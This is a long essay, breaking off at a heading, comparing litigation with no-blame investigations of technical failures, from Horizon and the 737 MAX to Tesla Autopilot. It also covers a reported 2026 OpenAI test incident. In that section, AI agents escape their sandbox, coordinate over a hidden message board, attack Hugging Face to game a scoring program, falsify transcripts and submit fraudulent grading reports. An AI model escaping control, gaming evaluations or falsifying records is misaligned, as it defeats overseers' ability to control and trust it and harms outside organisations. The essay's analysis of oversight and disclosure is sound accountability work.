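According to the Post Office Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, the court had agreed to use this trial to resolve questions about how Horizon operated and how reliable it was. The trial didn't try to decide who had done wrong, and separate trials would deal with the remaining issues. This made it unusually similar to a technical investigation, though with two opposing sides.

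The case was also slow. It began in 2016, and the judge ruled on Horizon in December 2019. The Post Office tried unsuccessfully to have him removed for bias, which delayed the expert evidence until June of that year. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case. The Court of Appeal used the judge's findings when it overturned 39 convictions in 2021.

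### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first crash within a year, with help from the NTSB. They found that Boeing had let MCAS depend on one sensor, had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction, and had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They also found that a repair company in Florida had probably miscalibrated the sensor, and that the airline had kept the aircraft flying after a similar problem on the previous flight.

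That was enough to show what Boeing had to change in the aircraft, but it explained less about why such an experienced company had approved the design. A congressional committee spent about 18 months on that question and collected some 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others. Its September 2020 report revealed that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. Notes from 2013 showed that employees planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because describing it as new could mean more scrutiny and more pilot training.

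The committee wanted to know who had failed, but it couldn't convict or fine anyone. Three months later, Congress passed a law to tighten aircraft certification, so the internal history was useful for prevention as well as blame.

Prosecutors obtained some of the most quoted evidence. In a 2016 message, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing gave the message to the Justice Department months before telling the FAA. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

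The criminal case produced a narrower explanation than the accident report or the congressional report. Forkner was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept changes to MCAS from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. After years of dispute over Boeing's agreement with prosecutors, a judge dismissed the case against the company in November 2025 at the government's request.

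Shareholders who sued the directors for failing to oversee safety obtained board minutes and emails that nobody else had made public. They used a Delaware law that lets shareholders with a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing inspect a company's records before they sue. In 2021 a judge allowed the suit to proceed, partly because the records suggested that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly discuss the subject. Two months later the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Because they settled, none of them had to explain the board's conduct at a trial.

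Safety investigators have loyalties too, though. When Ethiopia published its final report on the second crash in December 2022, the NTSB complained that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The Ethiopian government owned the airline and the manufacturer was American, so each country's investigators had some reason to prefer the explanation they gave.

### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

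The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) appeared 20 months later. Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*. That could have been enough time to stop, but the software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system hadn't recognised her as a jaywalker and that Uber hadn't designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's maker, had built in.

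The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It added that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little to address people's tendency to stop paying attention when they monitor automation. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. ISHN reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

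Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber with a crime. A year later they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation, more than five years after the crash.

The criminal inquiry did establish that a television programme had been playing on Vasquez's phone, an important fact that police learned from records they obtained from the streaming service Hulu with a search warrant. But the prosecution revealed nothing significant about the car that the NTSB hadn't already explained. A trial might have revealed more, since Vasquez's lawyers had every reason to question Uber's decisions, but the plea prevented one. Herzberg's family might also have obtained Uber's records in a lawsuit, but according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, Uber reportedly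 settled with them shortly after the crash.

This is the only one of the six cases in which investigators who couldn't punish anyone clearly produced the better account. The NTSB had engineers who could interpret Uber's records, and it could investigate the whole company, while prosecutors had to ask whether they could prove a crime against a particular defendant.

### Tesla's missing crash data

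On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Safety investigators had already described the general problem. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems on roads they weren't designed for, and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. The NTSB couldn't order Tesla to do either. When Benavides's family and Angulo sued, they relied on the same two weaknesses, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains.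 The lawsuit mainly added evidence about the Benavides crash itself.

Electrek (2025) uses the trial transcript to reconstruct what happened to that evidence. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packaged its video and sensor data into a file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Police repeatedly tried to get the data, and the plaintiffs' lawyers spent years asking for it, but Tesla denied having it.

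The plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, a mechanical engineer who reconstructs accidents, to examine the car's Autopilot computer. They also had help from a hacker who, according to The Spokesman-Review, had spent years taking such computers apart and copying their data. Deleted files often leave traces in memory, and the plaintiffs found enough to prove that the file had existed and that the car had sent it to Tesla. The recovered data showed what the cameras had detected before the impact, including Benavides. Koopman, from the Toyota case, explained how engineers can recover deleted data to a panel covered in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), though he had no direct knowledge of the Benavides investigation.

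Electrek accuses Tesla of years of deception. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. Either way, Tesla's denial was wrong, and the family could disprove it only by hiring somebody to search the car. Discovery had given them the right to the data, but this was of little use while Tesla said it didn't exist.

Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely at fault, but in August 2025 the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and told it to pay $243 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports. About $200 million of that was punitive damages. The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed Tesla's appeal, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*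 (2026). They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that such large awards would discourage useful innovation.

The verdict also seems to have made further trials less likely. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Tesla settled more of its pending cases afterwards. One concerned a Model S driver killed in a 2023 collision with a parked fire engine in California. Tesla settled that case confidentially in September 2026, before a jury could hear it. The prospect of large damages, which gave the Benavides family's lawyers a reason to investigate, now also gives Tesla a reason to settle before other lawyers present their evidence.

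### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. The state's health department used a formula to set each person's annual budget. Around 2011, the department notified some recipients that it was cutting their budgets, in some cases by about 40%. When they asked how it had calculated the new figures, the department refused to explain and called the formula a trade secret, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

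Participants could appeal to the department, but they couldn't show that a formula was wrong without seeing it. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho (2016), the judge recalled that the notices had made it very difficult for people to work out why their budgets had fallen. No outside body had reviewed the formula. The comparison here is therefore between a lawsuit and a weak internal appeals process.

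The original suit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in January 2012, as Courthouse News reports. The court temporarily stopped the cuts, restoring about $30 million a year in assistance, and the state had to make its formulas public. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could then check how the department had built the formula. The department had started with past records of what people's care cost, but many of the entries were incomplete or made no sense, and it had thrown out about two-thirds of them. The remaining records were a poor basis for predicting what everyone in the programme would need, and the results were less reliable in some parts of the state than in others.

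These are ordinary statistical errors, which a competent reviewer with access to the data could have found in a few weeks without anyone at the department confessing to anything. In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The plaintiffs, represented by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, wanted a fair system, and their case didn't depend on proving that any official had been careless.

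Finding the errors was much easier than getting them fixed. The state agreed in 2016 to develop a new system for about 4,000 people. It still hadn't introduced a fair one by 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court appointed a special master, an official to help speed up the work. The state also tried to stop participants from seeing the manual for the questionnaire used to assess their needs, because the publisher wanted the manual kept private. A judge refused to allow this, writing that withholding it throughout an appeal "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports.

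### Why six cases can't give a rate

People know about most of these cases because a lawsuit found something, so we can't conclude from them that lawsuits usually find something that other inquiries miss.

Suppose 200 people sue over faulty software. In 150 cases the company settles before an outside expert looks at the code, in 45 the expert finds nothing new, and in five the expert finds a serious hidden fault. Journalists and scholars will write about those five. Anyone who collected cases from their work might think lawsuits nearly always reveal hidden faults, when only 2.5% of these lawsuits did.

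The missing cases include more than 250 claims over deaths and injuries that Toyota settled after the Bookout verdict, according to Safety Research & Strategies. Outsiders mostly don't know whether those claims produced better evidence about the throttle, worse evidence or none. They know equally little about the crashes behind Tesla's confidential settlements.

The selection of cases also hides successful safety investigations. If safety investigators find the whole cause of a failure, a later lawsuit has little to add, and nobody cites the case as an example of what lawsuits can do. Horizon attracted so much attention partly because the earlier checks had failed so badly. A fair estimate would need a list of failures drawn up before anyone knew what the inquiries would find. Since 2021, for example, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or driver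 assistance. Researchers could take a random sample of those crashes and compare what police, safety investigators and litigants learned about each.

### Access, money and a reason to doubt

Six cases can still show how lawsuits uncover what went wrong. The threat of punishment seems to have mattered less than the power to see records and the money to pay someone who understood them. In Idaho the plaintiffs found the errors without seeking to punish anyone. For years subpostmasters faced prison, but the courts didn't learn the truth about Horizon until one side could read the error logs and pay an expert to analyse them. The NTSB, which can't punish anyone, explained the Uber crash better than the prosecutors did.

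Toyota is the hardest case for this view, because NASA accepted wrong information about the processor's memory even though it had expert engineers and unusually good access. Barr had more time and could see the monitoring chip's code. He also worked for people who wanted to prove Toyota wrong, so he had a strong reason to check Toyota's claims. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts this advantage. The same incentive may have encouraged him to say more about the cause of Bookout's crash than the evidence supported. NASA was more careful on that point.

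A safety investigator could use some of Barr's methods without his partisanship. NASA's engineers could have tested the memory themselves, or insisted on seeing the code for every chip. An agency could also hire a second team to challenge the first team's findings. None of this requires a finding of liability, but somebody has to want it done and pay for it.

Liability often supplies that money. Lawyers who work for a share of the award can afford to hire a forensic engineer, and investors funded the subpostmasters' case in the hope of a profit. If a government abolished such suits without giving investigators a budget and legal powers, it would probably lose the knowledge the suits produce. But an investigation funded by the prospect of damages usually stops when the company offers enough money to settle.

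Some of the secrecy that the lawsuits overcame was partly due to liability. The 2010 notes on Horizon show that staff worried about how a bug would affect legal cases, so litigation doesn't deserve credit for everything it revealed there. But the Post Office also feared that its branches would lose confidence in the system, and it would have had that reason for secrecy even if nobody could sue.

| Failure | Without blame | What fault-finding added or got wrong | Who could compel what | Time taken |
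|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's throttle | NASA found no likely electronic cause but didn't rule one out | Corrected facts Toyota had given NASA; the cause of the crash is still disputed. An earlier prosecution jailed a driver on doubtful grounds | NASA had the main code but not the monitoring chip's. Plaintiffs had both, and sworn testimony | NASA: 10 months. Bookout: six years from crash to verdict |
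| Horizon | The Post Office called it reliable; Second Sight reported two bugs | Prosecutions blamed subpostmasters; the civil suit exposed the error logs | Second Sight could compel nothing. Claimants had disclosure and cross-examination | Second Sight: about three years. Civil suit: more than three years |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Investigators explained the design faults, and errors by others | Revealed internal messages, test results and weak board oversight; the only person tried was acquitted | Congress and prosecutors could demand company records. Shareholders could inspect board papers | Indonesian report: one year. Congress: 18 months. Shareholder settlement: three years after the first crash |
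| Uber's test car | The NTSB explained the software, the driver's inattention and the company's safety culture | Police obtained the streaming records; the prosecution focused on the driver | The NTSB could subpoena records. Police could get search warrants | NTSB: 20 months. Guilty plea: over five years |
| Tesla's Autopilot | The NTSB had warned of the same design weaknesses after an earlier crash | Recovered crash data that Tesla had denied having; Tesla is appealing | The NTSB couldn't order design changes. Plaintiffs had discovery and the car's computer | NTSB warning: two years before this crash. Verdict: six years after it |
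| Idaho's budget formula | Internal appeals couldn't test a secret formula | Exposed unreliable data and statistical errors | Participants could compel nothing until the court ordered disclosure | Four years to the main ruling; no fair replacement by 2024 |

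## Frontier AI: company reports, an outside investigation and lawsuits

Lawsuits had made most of those six failures famous before anyone compared the lawsuits with other inquiries. The inquiries into a more recent failure can be compared while they are still under way. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI investigated itself, and two research organisations examined some of the evidence at its invitation. California subpoenaed the company and later sued it.

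The test measured how well AI models could attack computer systems, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but they began leaving each other messages and looking for ways to cheat. Hundreds of them took part in the attack, though no human had told them to.

### OpenAI's growing account

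Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI system. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. By then it had little chance of hiding its role, so the quick admission doesn't show how open it would be about an incident that no victim had noticed.

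In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said the agents had broken in to get the answers to the test. Two weeks later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its staff told a security conference that agents had used a secret message board throughout May and June, and had escaped again two days after staff cleaned up the affected system.

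The fullest account came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both included facts damaging to the company. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test of the same kind. OpenAI admits in the technical report that the on-call team advised there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

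OpenAI voluntarily published the decision of 27 June, although it would be useful evidence for a plaintiff. The attorneys general of 15 states had already written to demand more information, and Alabama had issued a subpoena that week, as CyberScoop reported. The legal danger evidently didn't prevent a fairly frank account, and may even have encouraged one, because OpenAI had reason to expect that the states would find out anyway.

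OpenAI explains little about why the on-call team thought the run could safely continue, the question a good postmortem would focus on. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI also left out the prompt it had given the agents. Hugging Face's own postmortem included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text.

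OpenAI's outside lawyers also had help from experts, including CrowdStrike. As in the breaches that Schwarcz and colleagues studied, this arrangement may let OpenAI withhold CrowdStrike's analysis as privileged, even though OpenAI has published its own conclusions.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other and about 700 of them joined the attack.

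They also corrected OpenAI's July explanation. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to the test, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. A company that believed the first explanation might respond by hiding the answers better, which wouldn't have stopped these agents. OpenAI's August summary describes a similar motive, but it drew partly on METR's work, so it is hard to tell who worked this out first.

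OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's research systems. METR's questions were about the agents, so it didn't examine why staff had let the June run continue. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from METR's inquiry.

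OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. As a safeguard, METR stated at the front of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without readers being able to tell. METR wrote that OpenAI had not. Readers of such a statement can at least learn that a company is keeping something important secret, though they have to trust METR's judgment of what is important.

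METR also acknowledged a pressure that NTSB investigators don't face. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It says this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models for its analysis.

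Cooperation also had advantages. OpenAI had planned for two days on site, but it invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers read the agents' reasoning within weeks of the attack, whereas the plaintiffs' experts in the Toyota case began reviewing the code more than four years after Bookout's crash.

Some problems with the evidence would have remained even if METR had been able to issue subpoenas. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would read the transcripts. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The researchers mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, which had played a minor part in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model that did most of the damage, so METR couldn't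 test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

### What outsiders traced without permission

Outside researchers, who had neither legal power nor an invitation to investigate, found incidents that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. They had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't made the episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

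According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that AI companies have no clear standard for what to report. The surgeons in Rome had a similar reason for not reporting perforated bowels. If OpenAI's explanation is true, a promise of immunity wouldn't have led it to disclose the episode, but a clear list of reportable events might have.

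Researchers also found from a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that the agents had requested a single address tens of thousands of times (Fortune, 2026). Later in September, the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used SEC and Census Bureau websites in unexpected ways (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce couldn't clearly attribute some of the other activity it found to OpenAI. It could probably have done so or ruled it out with OpenAI's internal logs, but it had no right to see them.

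*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by mid-October. In one of them, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. It learned of three of the latest four only in August or September, so at least part of the delay in disclosure was because OpenAI didn't know about them. It found these cases when it searched its old records in response to the Hugging Face attack.

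Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. If he is right, OpenAI could largely decide for itself which incidents to disclose.

### California's count of lost control

The states began with a letter on 4 August, in which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was secure. They told the company to preserve documents, data and internal communications, including those about earlier intrusions (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They also wanted it to protect employees from retaliation for reporting harmful conduct (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A company that deletes records after receiving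 such a letter will struggle to convince a judge that it did so innocently, a risk that a request for data from METR couldn't create.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The figure in the state's press release is "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

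The public had known since August that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than once. The complaint alleges more than 80 escapes and breaches, about four times the 19 incidents on OpenAI's list a month earlier. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI had disclosed 28. These counts may cover different kinds of incidents. For example, OpenAI's list includes a model that tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation it was grading, which the state may not count as a loss of control. The total also doesn't show how serious the undisclosed cases were.

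It is also unclear how much legal compulsion had to do with OpenAI disclosing the number. California had subpoenaed the company, but the state describes the answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may therefore have admitted the number in a letter or a meeting. Even so, it made the admission to an office that could demand records and sue. Journalists and researchers had by then spent months looking into the incidents without reporting such a figure.

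People who think blame suppresses information can cite the same complaint. California alleges that OpenAI thwarted the state's investigation by refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, OpenAI had published the embarrassing decision of 27 June but was much less forthcoming with a state that could punish it.

OpenAI rejects this account. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company as calling its response to the attack extensive and transparent. OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing misbehaviour. It also said that it would keep sharing information with the Attorney General, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

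No court has tested California's allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but doesn't claim direct knowledge. Companies can legitimately object to a subpoena, for instance because it is too broad, and the state then has to ask a judge to enforce it. The complaint gives only one side of that dispute, and its wording is slanted in places. It suggests that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own alert started the investigation, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

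The fine alone is unlikely to explain why OpenAI would resist. California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would owe up to $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for a company of that size. A court could instead count one violation for each customer misled, which would make the total far larger. California also wants court orders against the practices it objects to, and other claimants could use a full list of incidents in their own suits. OpenAI also has commercial secrets to protect, which was the reason it gave for some of the redactions in METR's report.

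The state also relied on OpenAI's own disclosures. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI had described such signs in August. Other developers may decide to publish less. But that would also be risky, since Hugging Face and the wiki researchers both found evidence that OpenAI didn't control. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have given its full list to an investigator that could demand it but couldn't fine the company, such as the AI investigation board that some lawmakers have proposed.

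### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during testing, and METR agreed to investigate at Anthropic too. This inquiry could show which of the limits on METR's OpenAI investigation were unavoidable. If Anthropic allows a wider scope or claims less power to redact, OpenAI could have done the same.

Comparing companies by their number of reported incidents would be misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so Anthropic's larger total may mean only that it publishes more. A regulator that ranked companies by these totals would penalize the company that disclosed the most.

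Companies that took part in a METR assessment in early 2026 shared only two more incidents, both anonymously. This is discouraging for confidential reporting, although a single assessment encourages reporting much less than a permanent system like NASA's does.

### Sycophancy and the suits over ChatGPT

OpenAI has also had to explain failures in which ChatGPT may have harmed its users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users found the new version sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a detailed postmortem on 2 May.

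According to the postmortem, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened another that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

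A lawsuit couldn't have produced this explanation within a week. But OpenAI was explaining a faulty product update, not an injury to a particular person, and it chose what to include. It didn't say who had decided to go ahead despite the testers' doubts, or exactly what the testers had written.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The faulty update came out two weeks after his death, so it can't have contributed. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, and the postmortem explains little about those.

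The parents wrote their complaint before discovery, but it still included information OpenAI hadn't published. They quoted conversations they had found on Adam's phone, in which they alleged ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. Their claim that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests matched what employees had told The Washington Post in 2024. In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide, based largely on rules the company had published.

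On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The suit probably prompted this admission, which other developers could learn from. In its formal answer in November, OpenAI denied causing the death and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides were quoting from the same conversations. Outsiders would need the full record to judge between them, but OpenAI filed its transcripts under seal.

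Discovery can also burden the people who sue. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial. Requests like that may deter other families from suing.

State officials have more power to investigate than a family does, because they can issue subpoenas before they sue. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. By June 2026 a group of states had subpoenaed the company over possible harm to users. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and had received no replies when Fortune (2026) ran the story. The states may therefore hold internal documents that others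 cannot learn from yet.

Florida sued that month. Its Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and alleges everything else on information and belief, so the state's claims about what OpenAI knew internally can't be read as findings from the company's files. Discovery could show, for example, whether any employee saw the messages flagged in Adam Raine's case or whether safety staff had objected to the design. Some cases will end before the public sees such evidence. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself, so no jury heard it.

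The complaints can't show how common such conversations are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Only OpenAI could make this estimate, because it holds the ordinary conversations as well as the ones that led to lawsuits. It published the figure two months after the Raines sued, and the suit may have influenced the decision to publish too.

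## How far litigation findings reach the people who could use them

The states suing OpenAI may obtain its internal records, but other developers can learn from those records only if somebody publishes them. Evidence from a lawsuit goes first to the opposing side's lawyers and experts. Regulators, engineers at other companies and people who use the same product may never see it.

### How evidence becomes secret

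A party that obtains a document in discovery can normally show it to anyone unless a protective order forbids it. Under the federal rules, a judge needs "good cause" to grant such an order. Many are blanket orders, which let each side decide which of its own documents to mark confidential. Those documents stay confidential unless the other side challenges the marking.

Sealing is a separate step with a stricter test. When a lawyer files a document with the court, for instance as an exhibit to a motion, it becomes a court record, which the public has a right to see. *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026) reports that in most federal circuits, a party that wants to seal a record must show a compelling interest in secrecy, and the judge must explain the decision. But in a proposal to the federal rule-makers, Engstrom cites a 2025 survey that found nearly half of federal districts had no general local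 rules on sealing.

A confidential settlement is a private contract in which the injured person accepts money and promises to keep the terms secret, and sometimes to return the documents. Gilbride and Placitella (2022), writing for other plaintiffs' lawyers, say that secret settlements make related cases longer and harder to settle.

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copying their articles, and a transcript from that case shows how testimony can be hidden from the public. The publishers wanted to know whether OpenAI could search its data for their work. On 8 April 2026 their lawyers questioned Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's chosen witness on the subject, for a second time, because the judge had found him badly prepared for the first. On 9 July they attached the transcript to a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, which made the transcript a court record. But the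 public copy of the motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves, redacts Monaco's main answers. It shows that one answer is on page 234, lines 5 to 21, and that OpenAI held a set of 78 million anonymised conversations, but not what Monaco said OpenAI had done with them.

### How often judges refuse

*Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to search the dockets of more than 2.2 million federal cases from 2005 to 2014. Both sides jointly made about 45% of the requests for protective orders. Judges refused only 3% to 5% of these joint requests, depending on the year. More than half of the judges who considered at least 25 joint requests never refused one.

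A high approval rate could mean that lawyers ask only for what a judge will accept, so the researchers also read 300 of the granted orders. Of these, 68% contained no mention of good cause, and 83% contained no specific assessment of why the parties needed secrecy. This is better evidence than the approval rate that judges grant secrecy without scrutiny, though the law varies by region. Appeals courts in three circuits require judges to find good cause even when both sides agree. In two others, including the one that covers California, agreement is enough until somebody challenges the secrecy, so a judge there who signs without comment is following the rules. The data also leave out state courts, which hear many injury cases.

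Plaintiffs' lawyers mostly agree to confidentiality orders to get documents sooner, because a defendant that knows its files will stay private has less reason to fight over each one. Rivalry makes lawyers search hard for evidence but does little to get it published, because publication may help neither client. The people who would object to the secrecy, such as other drivers of the same car, aren't part of the case.

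Some judges object to secrecy even when both sides agree to it. In December 2025, a magistrate judge in Massachusetts rejected an order that both sides had proposed in a copyright suit against the AI music company Suno (Levenson, 2025). The order would have required them to ask the court to seal documents merely because one side had marked the material confidential. The judge invited them to submit a revised version.

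Reuters (2019) examined the 115 biggest product liability cases that federal courts had consolidated over 20 years and found that in 55 of them judges had let the parties file health and safety information under seal. Judges gave no explanation in 85% of the cases with such secrecy, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2019). Reuters also reports that hundreds of thousands of people died or were seriously injured after judges allowed sealing in a handful of cases. Secrecy didn't necessarily cause all of that harm. Even if the documents had been public, many of those people might have used the products, and regulators might have been slow to act.

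### Firestone and the ignition switch

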